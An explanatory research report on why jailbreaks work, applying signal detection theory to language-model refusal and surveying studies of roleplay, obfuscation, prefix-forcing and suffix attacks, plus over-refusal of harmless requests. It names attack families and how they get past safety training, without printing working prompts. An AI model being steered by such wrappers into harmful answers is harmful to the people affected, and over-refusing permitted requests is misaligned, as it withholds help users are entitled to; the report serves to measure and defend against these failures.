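# Do jailbreaks blind language models to harm or shift their threshold for refusing?

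## Jailbreaks, refusal and signal detection theory

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for weapons instructions, help with fraud and the like, but users have been finding ways around this training since ChatGPT came out. When a jailbreak works, the reason is not obvious. The model may no longer be able to tell the harmful request from a harmless one. It may still be able to tell them apart, but need more evidence of harm before it refuses. Or it may register the harm while reading the request, but that information never reaches the point where the answer begins. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and the usual statistic, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer), does not distinguish between them.

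### How chat models refuse, and how people get round it

A chat model starts as a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, using human preferences and feedback from other AI models, to decline certain categories of request. Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour, not a rule in the software. The model declines when training has made a refusal the most likely continuation of the conversation. Many companies also run separate filters on inputs and outputs, but this report is about the model's own refusals.

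That learned behaviour errs in both directions. Models comply with some harmful requests, and they also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, describes how over-refusal has led researchers to look for "safe completions", answers that help within limits instead of declining outright. A model can therefore respond safely without refusing, which makes it harder to score models by counting refusals.

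Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. The text that the attacker puts around the request, or adds to it, is the wrapper. (For attacks that rewrite the request itself the word is a bit of a stretch.) The main families are these:

- Persona and roleplay attacks set up a character or a fictional scene in which answering is part of the role.
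- Persuasive rewriting leaves the request readable and supplies a respectable-sounding reason for granting it.
- Obfuscation and code attacks hide the request in a cipher, an encoding or a programming task that the model has to unpack.
- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens that a search algorithm finds, usually with access to the model's weights, and appends to the request.

Attackers freely combine these methods. For example, AIM, one of seven attacks tested in *TERM* (2026), a paper on defences, gives the model a persona and also dictates how its answer should open. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge, where participants deliberately try to break a model, by type of attack. Impersonation and fiction accounted for 51% of the dialogues. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family, 9.4%. The organisers did not allow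 optimisation methods, so the figures do not cover suffixes.

### Signal detection theory

Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. Men with cancer tend to have more of it than men without, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off will miss some cancers and flag some healthy men. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* gives uncorrected figures from a Finnish screening trial. A cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre caught 86.3% of the cancers and correctly cleared 94.4% of the men without cancer. With the same blood samples and assay, lowering the cut-off to 3 raised the share of cancers caught to 94.4% and reduced the share of men without cancer correctly cleared to 89.4%.

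Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s, generalises this. As Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets it out, every case yields some amount of evidence on a single scale. Cases with the signal (here, cancer) form one bell curve and cases without it form another, lower on the scale and overlapping the first. The decision-maker answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. A "yes" to a real signal is a hit, and a "yes" when there is no signal is a false alarm. If the two curves have the same width, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate between them determine the whole picture, which three numbers describe:

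- Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero the curves coincide and the evidence is useless.
- The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Higher means fewer "yes" answers of both kinds.
- The cut-off, λ, is the position of that same line measured from the centre of the no-signal curve alone.

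Only two of the three are independent, because λ equals c plus half of d′. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* explains this relation using the terms "relative" and "absolute" criterion. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which changes with the cut-off, whereas in signal detection theory it means d′, which is meant to stay the same when only the cut-off moves. In the PSA figures, d′ is nearly constant, at about 2.7 for the higher cut-off and 2.8 for the lower.

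The percentage of correct answers does not have this property. Wixted imagines two people in a test of memory for faces. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average of 74% correct. The second person seems to have a worse memory, but both have a d′ of 2 and differ only in how readily they say "old".

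The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from one end of the scale to the other. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and each cut-off corresponds to a point on it. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen signal case ranks above a randomly chosen no-signal case, with 0.5 for guessing. It measures how well the evidence separates the two groups but not where the decision-maker sets the cut-off, and understanding a jailbreak requires both.

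### Refusal as a detection task

The translation to chat models is short. Harmful requests are the signal and refusal is the "yes". A hit is a harmful request that the model refuses, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it refuses. A high c then means a model that is *less* willing to refuse. (Readers of the wider literature should check each paper's convention, because where "yes" means "act", a high c describes the more cautious model.)

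Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this mapping to 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The average c was 0.30 with instructions that put refusal first and 0.55 with instructions that put answering first, and the difference was in the same direction in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. Three of the 13 were proprietary frontier models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests per condition. The result shows that text around an unchanged request can shift the threshold while leaving discrimination more or less unchanged, although system prompts are not jailbreaks.

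Research outside safety offers similar evidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models judge that an action is warranted. Two models scored almost identically, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool, though one hardly ever called it and the other called it most of the time. By editing the models' internal activity, and separately by retraining four models on their own edited behaviour, Dong and colleagues moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Whether jailbreaks also change one without the other is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between families.

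Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping of signal detection theory onto language models "functional, not literal", meaning that it is a way to decompose performance and does not imply that the model contains an observer weighing evidence. That study, which looked at factual questions and not at refusal, also found that the two curves had unequal widths in every condition, so the equal-width formulas are at best an approximation. Gupta and Tanwisuth count every response that is not a refusal as a "no", which groups safe completions, such as clarifying questions, with full compliance. They also warn that their d′ describes how refusals sort harmful from harmless requests and does not directly measure whether the model recognises harm. Most of the difficulty in diagnosing a jailbreak follows from this last limitation.

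Psychologists have had a similar debate about people. In experiments on inattentional blindness, participants busy with another task fail to report an obvious object in front of them, and the textbook conclusion is that they did not see it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) added a follow-up question about the object and trials with no object. Of the people who had just denied noticing anything, 63.6% correctly said which side the object had been on, where guessing would give 50%. The trials with no object supplied the missing false-alarm rate and showed that participants leaned towards answering "no". Part of the blindness was therefore reluctance to report, but 63.6% is far enough below 100% that part of it probably was not. In a jailbreak experiment, harmless requests placed in the same wrapper would serve as the trials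 with no object. Researchers need the false-alarm rate from those requests to calculate d′ and c.

### Looking inside the model

An experimenter studying a person sees only the answers, but one studying a model whose weights are available can also look at the computation. The model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its contribution to a running total called the residual stream. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two places in the prompt matter most for refusal. The request position covers the tokens of the user's request. The answer-start position covers the template tokens that the chat software inserts after the request, which the model processes last before it starts to write.

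A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as harmfulness, from the activations. A simpler tool is the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. This difference is the harmfulness direction when measured at the end of the request, and the refusal direction, which controls whether the model refuses, when measured just before the answer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that anything later in the computation uses it.

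### Lower sensitivity, a moved criterion and transmission loss

A jailbreak that blinds a model to harm lowers its sensitivity, so harmful requests inside the jailbreak's wrapper produce much the same evidence as harmless ones. A jailbreak that shifts the threshold moves the criterion and leaves the evidence as good as before. A third possibility, which can be called transmission loss, is that the model detects the harm when it processes the request, but the information is weak by the time it affects the decision to refuse.

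The best reason to take it seriously comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same four roleplay wrappers. The wrappers reduced refusal of the harmful requests from between 41% and 99% to at most about 10%. The paper then measured the difference between harmful and harmless activations along the direction that separates them without a wrapper. In the later layers, for requests where the wrapper had removed the refusal, this difference kept 75–80% of its strength at the request position but only 9–14% at the answer-start position. Where the model still refused despite the wrapper, the answer-start figure was 26–30%, so failed attacks also weaken the difference there, but less. The paper describes a pattern across positions and does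 not claim to have identified a mechanism of transfer.

For requests inside a wrapper, the three accounts predict the following.

| Failure | Harmful requests | Harmless requests, same wrapper | Harm reading at the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | Fewer refusals | About as many refusals as before, or more | Harmful and harmless closer together |
| Moved criterion | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, if there were any to lose | Still well separated |
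| Transmission loss | Fewer refusals | Little change, or fewer refusals | Still well separated |

The success rate on harmful requests cannot show whether a jailbreak blinded the model to harm or shifted its threshold for refusing, because either change would reduce refusals. Refusal rates on harmless requests can help distinguish the two, but only if the set includes borderline requests that the model sometimes refuses, like those in XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous. Models refuse plainly innocent questions so rarely that a shifted threshold could not noticeably lower the rate.

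Even then, c can mislead. Suppose the two groups lie three standard deviations apart with the cut-off halfway between them, so that c is 0 and λ is 1.5. A wrapper then disguises the harmful requests, which narrows the gap to one standard deviation, while the cut-off stays where it was relative to the harmless requests. The midpoint moves down, so c rises from 0 to 1. A reader who looks only at c will report a shifted threshold, although the wrapper has only made harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones. Keeping both measures prevents this mistake, because λ is still 1.5.

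Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish transmission loss from blindness or a moved criterion, because it can look like either. Suppose the evidence of harm reaches the decision at half strength. If most of the random variation enters after the weak link, harmful and harmless requests end up closer together relative to their spread, so refusal-based d′ falls and the result looks like blindness. If the variation was already in the evidence, halving it shrinks the gap and the spread equally. Then d′ does not change, but a fixed cut-off is further out relative to the smaller spread, so the result looks like a moved criterion.

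Refusal rates also can't distinguish a jailbreak that raises the model's threshold for refusing from one that makes every request, harmful or not, seem milder by the same amount. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* makes this point about human vision. Behaviour shows only where the threshold lies relative to the evidence, so finding out which of the two moved requires a direct measure of the internal state. Such measures exist for language models, but psychologists mostly lack them for people.

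### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work predates most of these measurements. In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways. In the first, competing objectives, the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions and produce plausible text against its training to be safe. One such attack asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests under this attack, compared with 6% when it was asked to begin with only a greeting. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the request comes in a form that the model learned to handle from its vast training text but that its much narrower safety training never covered. The standard example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

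Jailbreaks that exploit mismatched generalisation can seem like blindness, while those that exploit competing objectives roughly fit the idea of a shifted threshold, because the harmful request is often stated plainly and something else outweighs it. But an attack that fixes the opening words of the answer may bypass the weighing of harm altogether, which is closer to losing the signal in transmission than to raising the threshold for refusing.

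The second reading is less well supported. A lack of safety training in Base64 implies that the model did not learn to refuse in Base64, but it may still register what the decoded request asks for. GPT-4 refused 66% of the requests in the main Base64 attack, and in one published transcript it wrote out the decoded request in English before declining it. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear response to 91% of the same requests because it could not read them. Obfuscation works only when the model understands a request well enough to comply and still does not refuse. Wei and colleagues could not observe what happens to the harm information in those cases because they had no access to the models' weights.

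Two more of their results are hard to express in terms of signal detection theory. The strongest fixed attacks combined both principles, and the best of them succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but there is no way to tell how much each principle contributed. Claude v1.3, which gave no harmful answers under AIM, also refused a harmless control question about a mythical creature under AIM and one other roleplay wrapper. That looks more like a very low threshold for refusing anything in such a wrapper than good discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, though one question is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

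All of these models have been superseded, but the two hypotheses are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for failure as still poorly understood. Both hypotheses concern flaws in training, whereas sensitivity, criterion and transmission describe what happens inside one model under one attack. A single training flaw could appear as a change in any of the three.

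## Measuring sensitivity and criterion from refusal rates

Measuring a jailbreak's effect on sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) requires four refusal rates. An experimenter gives the model a set of harmful requests and a matched set of harmless ones, presenting each request once plain and once inside the jailbreak wrapper. The two plain rates give d′ and c in ordinary use, and the two wrapped rates give them under the jailbreak. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works on proprietary models.

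### The four-cell design

The attack success rate comes from only one of these four cells, the harmful requests in the wrapper. In the equal-width model, the hit rate there depends on both measures at once:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion of the bell curve. If a model refuses half of the wrapped harmful requests, d′ could be 3.29 and c 1.645, or both could be zero, which would mean the model refuses at random.

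The plain harmful requests provide a baseline for interpreting an attack's success rate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe answers to 20.31% of requests for sexual content without any attack and 17.67% under attack. Without the baseline, the 17.67% would look like a modest success for the attackers, even though unsafe answers were less common under attack.

The wrapped harmless requests show whether a model is reacting to the harm or to the wrapper. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a harm detector, trained on plain requests, that fired on every harmful request in a jailbreak template. It also fired on 78% of edgy but harmless requests in the same template. After it was retrained with wrapped harmless examples, the detector fired on none of the harmless requests and still caught every harmful one. Testing without wrapped harmless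 requests would have missed this improvement.

The harmless requests should differ from the harmful ones only in the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their harmless counterparts by hand, but nobody validated them independently, and the paper lists two defective pairs: one "harmless" request was still harmful and another was malformed. The wrapper should also be identical for both members of a pair. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which builds a dataset for training probes, is a good model here. It has 261 wrappers, most of them from public collections of jailbreaks, and puts both requests of a pair into the same wrapper, byte for byte. (Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, use the same four cells with 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, but score harmful output instead of refusal.)

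Other settings also have to match across the cells, and three are easy to get wrong:

- The system prompt. In Chowdhury and colleagues' main comparison, the Llama and Qwen models received a one-line system message with the plain requests and none with the wrapped ones. Gemma's chat template has no place for a system message, so only the Gemma figures isolate the wrapper.
- The number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes attacks scored on a single response from those scored on the best of several. If a model refuses a plain request 95% of the time and its responses are independent, the chance that it refuses ten times running is only 60%. Ten attempts at the wrapped requests and one at the plain ones would therefore make a useless wrapper look effective.
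- The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In Cacioli's study of factual questions, raising the temperature changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity.

### Calculating d′, c and λ

The formulas use the function z, the inverse of Φ, which turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

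d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

λ = −z(FA)

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the standard treatment of sensitivity and criterion in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones when no jailbreak is used, and two different attacks each lower its refusal rate on harmful requests to 50%.

| Condition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | λ |
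|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 | 1.645 |
| Attack A | 50% | 0.05% | 3.29 | 1.645 | 3.29 |
| Attack B | 50% | 5% | 1.645 | 0.82 | 1.645 |

Both attacks have the same success rate. Attack A moves only the criterion, so d′ is unchanged and the model now refuses almost no harmless requests. Attack B halves the sensitivity and leaves the cut-off, λ, where it was. However, c still rises from 0 to 0.82 because it is measured from the midpoint between the harmless and harmful distributions, which has moved.

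λ can mislead too: a wrapper that itself looks suspicious adds to the evidence of harm from harmless requests, which lowers λ without moving the cut-off.

### When the model refuses almost nothing harmless

The two attacks differ only in how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is 0.05% of the time under attack A and 5% under attack B. With 100 harmless requests, attack A would almost certainly produce no refusals and attack B about five. That would be weak evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.06 on an exact test.

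A count of zero also breaks the formula, since z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests in each cell before taking the rates. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, tested it by simulation and found that it always underestimates d′. This bias can mislead a jailbreak experiment because it is largest when there are no false alarms, and a criterion shift can eliminate them. In the example, the corrected d′ is 3.21 for the plain requests and 2.58 under attack A, which has 50 hits and no false alarms. The corrected d′ drops by 0.63 even though the attack did not change sensitivity.

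Smaller corrections reduce the problem but don't remove it. Brown and White's *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability* recommends adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count when more trials can't be run. With 0.25, the same data give 3.25 and 2.81. Running more trials is better, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, an experimenter would need 2,000 harmless requests to expect one refusal.

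It takes less work to use harmless requests that the model often refuses. Suppose it refuses 30% of them without a jailbreak, and 95% of the harmful ones. The same shift in criterion would lower these rates to 1.5% and 50%. With 100 requests in each cell, the corrected d′ would barely change, from 2.12 before the attack to about 2.06 after it. An attack that lowered only sensitivity would leave 30 refusals of harmless requests instead of one or two, a difference that is clear without a statistical test.

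Finding such requests takes some work. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals, using requests written at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of the requests written to be borderline and 57% of those at the next level up, "likely harmful". Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. A request's label is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse it, and the experimenter has to measure that rate on the model being tested. The experimenter should then measure the baseline in a separate run, because requests selected for having been refused once will, on average, be refused less often the next time, even without a jailbreak wrapper.

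Borderline requests also lower d′ because they lie closer to the harmful ones. Researchers can still compare d′ between plain and wrapped versions of the same requests, but not across different sets of requests.

Strong attacks cause a similar problem when refusal rates fall to zero. In Chowdhury and colleagues' study, Qwen3-14B refused 99.4% of the 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, when they were asked plainly, but none when they were put in any of the four roleplay wrappers. If a model also refuses no wrapped harmless requests, the correction makes d′ zero. This zero doesn't show whether the model is blind to harm, because a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones would also refuse neither if its cut-off were high enough.

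Weakening the attack can bring refusal rates back into a measurable range. Chowdhury and colleagues split their wrappers into a persona, a scenario and a suffix of instructions, then tested every combination. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 78.0% with no wrapper, 64.0% with the scenario alone, 23.7% with the scenario and suffix, and 4.4% with all three parts. The two partial wrappers would be more useful for estimating d′ than the full one, provided they have the same kind of effect on the model.

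### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Experimenters seldom read all the responses themselves. The simplest automatic method is to search for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases on about 215,000 responses and notes that a response can contain a refusal phrase and still comply, while an unusually worded refusal can match nothing on the list. Missed refusals could well be more common inside a roleplay wrapper, where the model may decline in character. The error rate would then differ between plain and wrapped prompts, and the difference would look like an effect of the attack.

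Even a constant error rate distorts the comparison. If the judge in the attack A example labels 2% of real answers as refusals and makes no other mistakes, the recorded false-alarm rate cannot fall much below 2%. Measured d′ then drops from 3.14 without the attack to 2.07 with it, although the true value is 3.29 in both cases. Testing more requests would not correct this. Someone should therefore read every apparent refusal of a wrapped harmless request. There will usually be few, and they affect the estimate more than anything else in the experiment.

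More capable judges, which are themselves language models, also produce conflicting labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluation methods on the same underlying model and found substantial differences in how well they matched human labels. All six did worse on ambiguous responses that were not outright refusals. The problem is worse when harmful and harmless requests are judged by different instructions, which is common. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence, the judge checks whether responses to harmful requests materially provide harmful content, and whether responses to harmless requests withhold useful help. This suits the evaluation of a defence but would inflate d′, because a vague reply to a harmful request would count as safe, and so as a hit, while an equally vague reply to a harmless request might count as an answer. To measure d′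 and c, the same definition of refusal has to apply in all four cells, and the judge should not be told which cell a response came from.

Partial answers are common enough to affect these measurements. When Chowdhury and colleagues used only the persona and scenario parts of their wrappers, 25.8% of responses to harmful requests were neither refusals nor harmful compliance. Gondil compared two definitions of refusal, one that counts partial refusals and one that does not. Switching definitions changed the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models' predictions by 15 to 32 percentage points. The change was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B, which tends to refuse completely or not at all. The switch also reversed the order of Llama and GPT-5.2. A jailbreak that turns flat refusals into partial ones would appear to have a large effect under one definition and none under the other, so it is worth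 calculating d′ and c both ways.

### When the two curves have different widths

Cacioli found that the two curves differ in width in 168,000 trials where three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions. The test replots the ROC curve with both rates converted by z, which gives a straight line if the two curves are bell-shaped, with a slope of 1 if they are equally wide. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence for correct answers, the signal in that study, varied more than the evidence for incorrect ones. The models trained to follow instructions had the lowest slopes.

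Refusals could plausibly behave the same way, since a set of harmful requests usually ranges from blatant to barely recognisable. If the slope is below 1, raising the cut-off increases the calculated d′ even though the two curves have not moved. With a slope of 0.6, raising the cut-off by one standard deviation adds 0.4 to d′. This error is in the opposite direction to the one from the log-linear correction, and it can hide a real loss of sensitivity.

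A measure called d_a allows for unequal widths, where s is the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

(Cacioli prints the formula with s attached to the hit rate, which is correct only if s is the ratio of the widths the other way up.)

The four-cell design gives one point per condition, and estimating a slope takes at least two. One way to get more points is to score each response on a graded scale, such as the probability that the model assigns to a refusal, and then vary the threshold for counting a response as a refusal. Computing the area under the resulting curve requires no assumption about widths, but converting that area to d′ does. Another way is to repeat the experiment under several system prompts that make the model more or less likely to refuse. This works only if the prompts do not change sensitivity. In Cacioli's study, a cautious system prompt did change it, lowering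 d_a by between 0.11 and 0.25 and moving c by at most 0.11.

### What system prompts do to d′ and c

For refusals, the evidence on this point comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth, whose results are more encouraging. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority: answer, refuse, ask for clarification, rely on evidence, follow the hierarchy of instructions, distrust outside sources, give limited safe help, or treat harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity: vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones added conditions for applying it, and the third kind also gave instructions for doubtful cases. They wrote three wordings of each version, for a total of 72 system prompts.

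Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. The table gives each factor's partial η² for all 13 models. Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
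| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model affected both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) far more than the prompt did. Among prompt families, d′ differed most between answer-first prompts (2.46) and evidence-first (2.25) or clarify-first prompts (2.28). Most other pairs of families did not differ significantly. Clearer prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, so the models refused more readily, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

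The figures for the three frontier models need more caution. To compare models fairly, Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered. Only eight of these were unsafe, so on a single pass, one more or one fewer refusal changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern held, with a partial η² for prompt family of 0.060 on d′ and 0.215 on c. But individual d′ values, such as 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, do not support ranking these models against those that answered all 850 requests.

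The labels are another weak point. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the responses without seeing the requests. One human rater checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final label on 68.6% of them. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) and poor for safe help (5 of 27). The judge labelled most of the disputed safe-help responses as compliance, which doesn't affect d′ because neither label counts as a refusal, but it labelled six of them as refusals.

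Unlike attacks, these system prompts openly stated a different policy, and none was designed to disguise a harmful request or fix the opening words of the answer. The results make a criterion shift a credible explanation for some jailbreaks, but they are not evidence that any particular jailbreak works that way.

### Applying the measures to a roleplay jailbreak

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated d′ and c for jailbreak attacks, but Chowdhury and colleagues reported refusal rates for all four cells in three models, which are enough for a rough calculation. The table uses AdvBench, with 520 requests in each cell and the log-linear correction. It covers the wrapper that presents the request as historical case analysis, which left the most refusals to work with. Each entry gives the plain value and then the wrapped one.

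| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% → 12.7% | 18.1% → 0.8% | 0.98 → 1.24 | 0.42 → 1.76 | 0.91 → 2.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% → 13.3% | 1.9% → 0.8% | 3.22 → 1.27 | 0.44 → 1.75 | 2.05 → 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% → 17.3% | 1.3% → 0.4% | 3.99 → 1.65 | 0.19 → 1.76 | 2.19 → 2.59 |

Gemma is the most informative case because it refused many harmless requests without the wrapper and its system prompt did not change. The wrapper cut refusals of harmless requests from about 94 to 4. If it had only made harmful requests harder to recognise, that number would have stayed near 94, so that effect alone does not explain this jailbreak. Sensitivity did not fall, and its small rise is within sampling error. The same model and wrapper give a similar result on HarmBench, where d′ rose from 1.51 to 1.84.

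Unequal widths could still change this reading. If sensitivity did not change, the two Gemma points on AdvBench imply a slope of 0.82, which is inside Cacioli's range. If the true slope were 0.52, at the bottom of that range, a pure criterion shift would have left Gemma refusing 24% of the harmful requests. It refused only 12.7%, so the wrapper would also have reduced sensitivity. With the other three wrappers, Gemma refused at most ten harmful requests and two harmless ones, so the resulting d′ values, between 0.5 and 0.7, are too uncertain to interpret.

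Llama and Qwen2.5 seem to show the opposite pattern, with large falls in d′ and little change in λ, but the test was almost bound to produce this result. At Llama's wrapped hit rate of 13.3%, the corrected d′ would have been only 2.0 even with no false alarms, so it was certain to fall from 3.22 however the wrapper worked. Llama did refuse four wrapped harmless requests, which is some evidence against a pure criterion shift, since under equal widths such a shift should have left no refusals of harmless requests. But four requests from an unvalidated set are weak evidence, and the system message also changed.

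### Why refusals alone cannot locate the failure

Refusal-based d′ covers the whole chain from reading the request to writing the answer, so transmission loss can lower it just as blindness does.

In the worked example, transmission loss alone could produce the refusal rates of either attack. The plain rates of 95% and 5% result if the harmful requests are centred on 3.29 on the evidence scale, the harmless ones on 0, and the cut-off is 1.645. If a wrapper halves the evidence on its way to the decision and changes nothing else, the harmful requests are centred on 1.645, exactly at the cut-off, so the model refuses half of them. If the random variation enters after the halving, the model still refuses 5% of the harmless requests, as under attack B. If the variation is halved along with the evidence, the model refuses 0.05% of them, as under attack A. If some variation enters before the halving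 and some after, the rate falls in between.

The Gemma figures are ambiguous in the same way, since either a higher threshold or a weakened signal could have produced them. Chowdhury and colleagues' internal measurements favour the weakened signal.

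## Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises harm is to ask it. The experimenter takes a wrapped request that the model has answered and, in a fresh conversation, shows it the same text and asks whether the request is harmful. A "yes" shows that the model can still find the harm despite the wrapper. A "no" may mean that the wrapper blinded the model, but a wrapper that dictates how the model answers requests can also distort its answer to this question. The check works on proprietary models too. Its weakness is that a model may recognise harm when asked to judge a request but not when answering it, which is when the jailbreak succeeded.

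### The gap between judging and answering

*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 500 prompts from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and embeds it in a routine task such as filling in a table. Five open models judged whether each prompt was harmful and, separately, responded to it. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

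| Model | Prompts judged harmful | Prompts answered safely | Judged harmful, answered harmfully | Share of harmful answers where the model had judged the prompt harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | over 99% |

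In four of the five models, at least 85% of the harmful answers were to prompts that the model classified as harmful when asked. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to identify the harm in 44% of the prompts it answered harmfully, so blindness could explain a good part of its failures under this attack. Under DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction, the same model classified every prompt as harmful but answered only 34% of them safely.

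All of these prompts were harmful, so the figures don't include a false-alarm rate. A model that classifies every prompt in a ReNeLLM wrapper as harmful would also score 100%.

A gap can also arise when the model recognises harm no better while judging than while answering, because the cut-off for calling a request harmful may well be lower than the cut-off for refusing it. Attack B from the worked example halves d′ to 1.645 and leaves the model refusing 50% of harmful requests. If the model judges requests on the same evidence, but with a cut-off one standard deviation lower, it will call 84% of the harmful requests harmful. Half of the sensitivity has still gone, though the difference of 34 percentage points could be mistaken for proof that recognition survived the attack. Testing wrapped harmless requests would reveal the loss, because the model would call 26% of them harmful too, and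 d′ calculated from its verdicts would also be 1.645. The judging test therefore needs the same four cells as the refusal test.

### Mismatches without a jailbreak

Models' statements about their refusals don't always match their behaviour, even on plain requests. Gondil had models predict their own refusals, then gave them each request again in a fresh context and calculated d′ and c for the predictions. The signal in this study is the model's own refusal, and a "yes" is a prediction of refusal. So d′ measures how well the predictions match behaviour, not how well the model recognises harm, and a negative c means the model predicts refusal too readily.

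| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same d′, but Llama was wrong far more often because it kept predicting refusals that didn't happen. Sonnet 4 also wrongly predicted refusal 60 times, but wrongly predicted an answer only three times. Its error rate was 9.0% on requests written to be borderline and 20.7% at the next level up, "likely harmful". These mismatches occurred without a jailbreak wrapper, so an experimenter who finds a similar mismatch under a jailbreak has to know how large it was without one.

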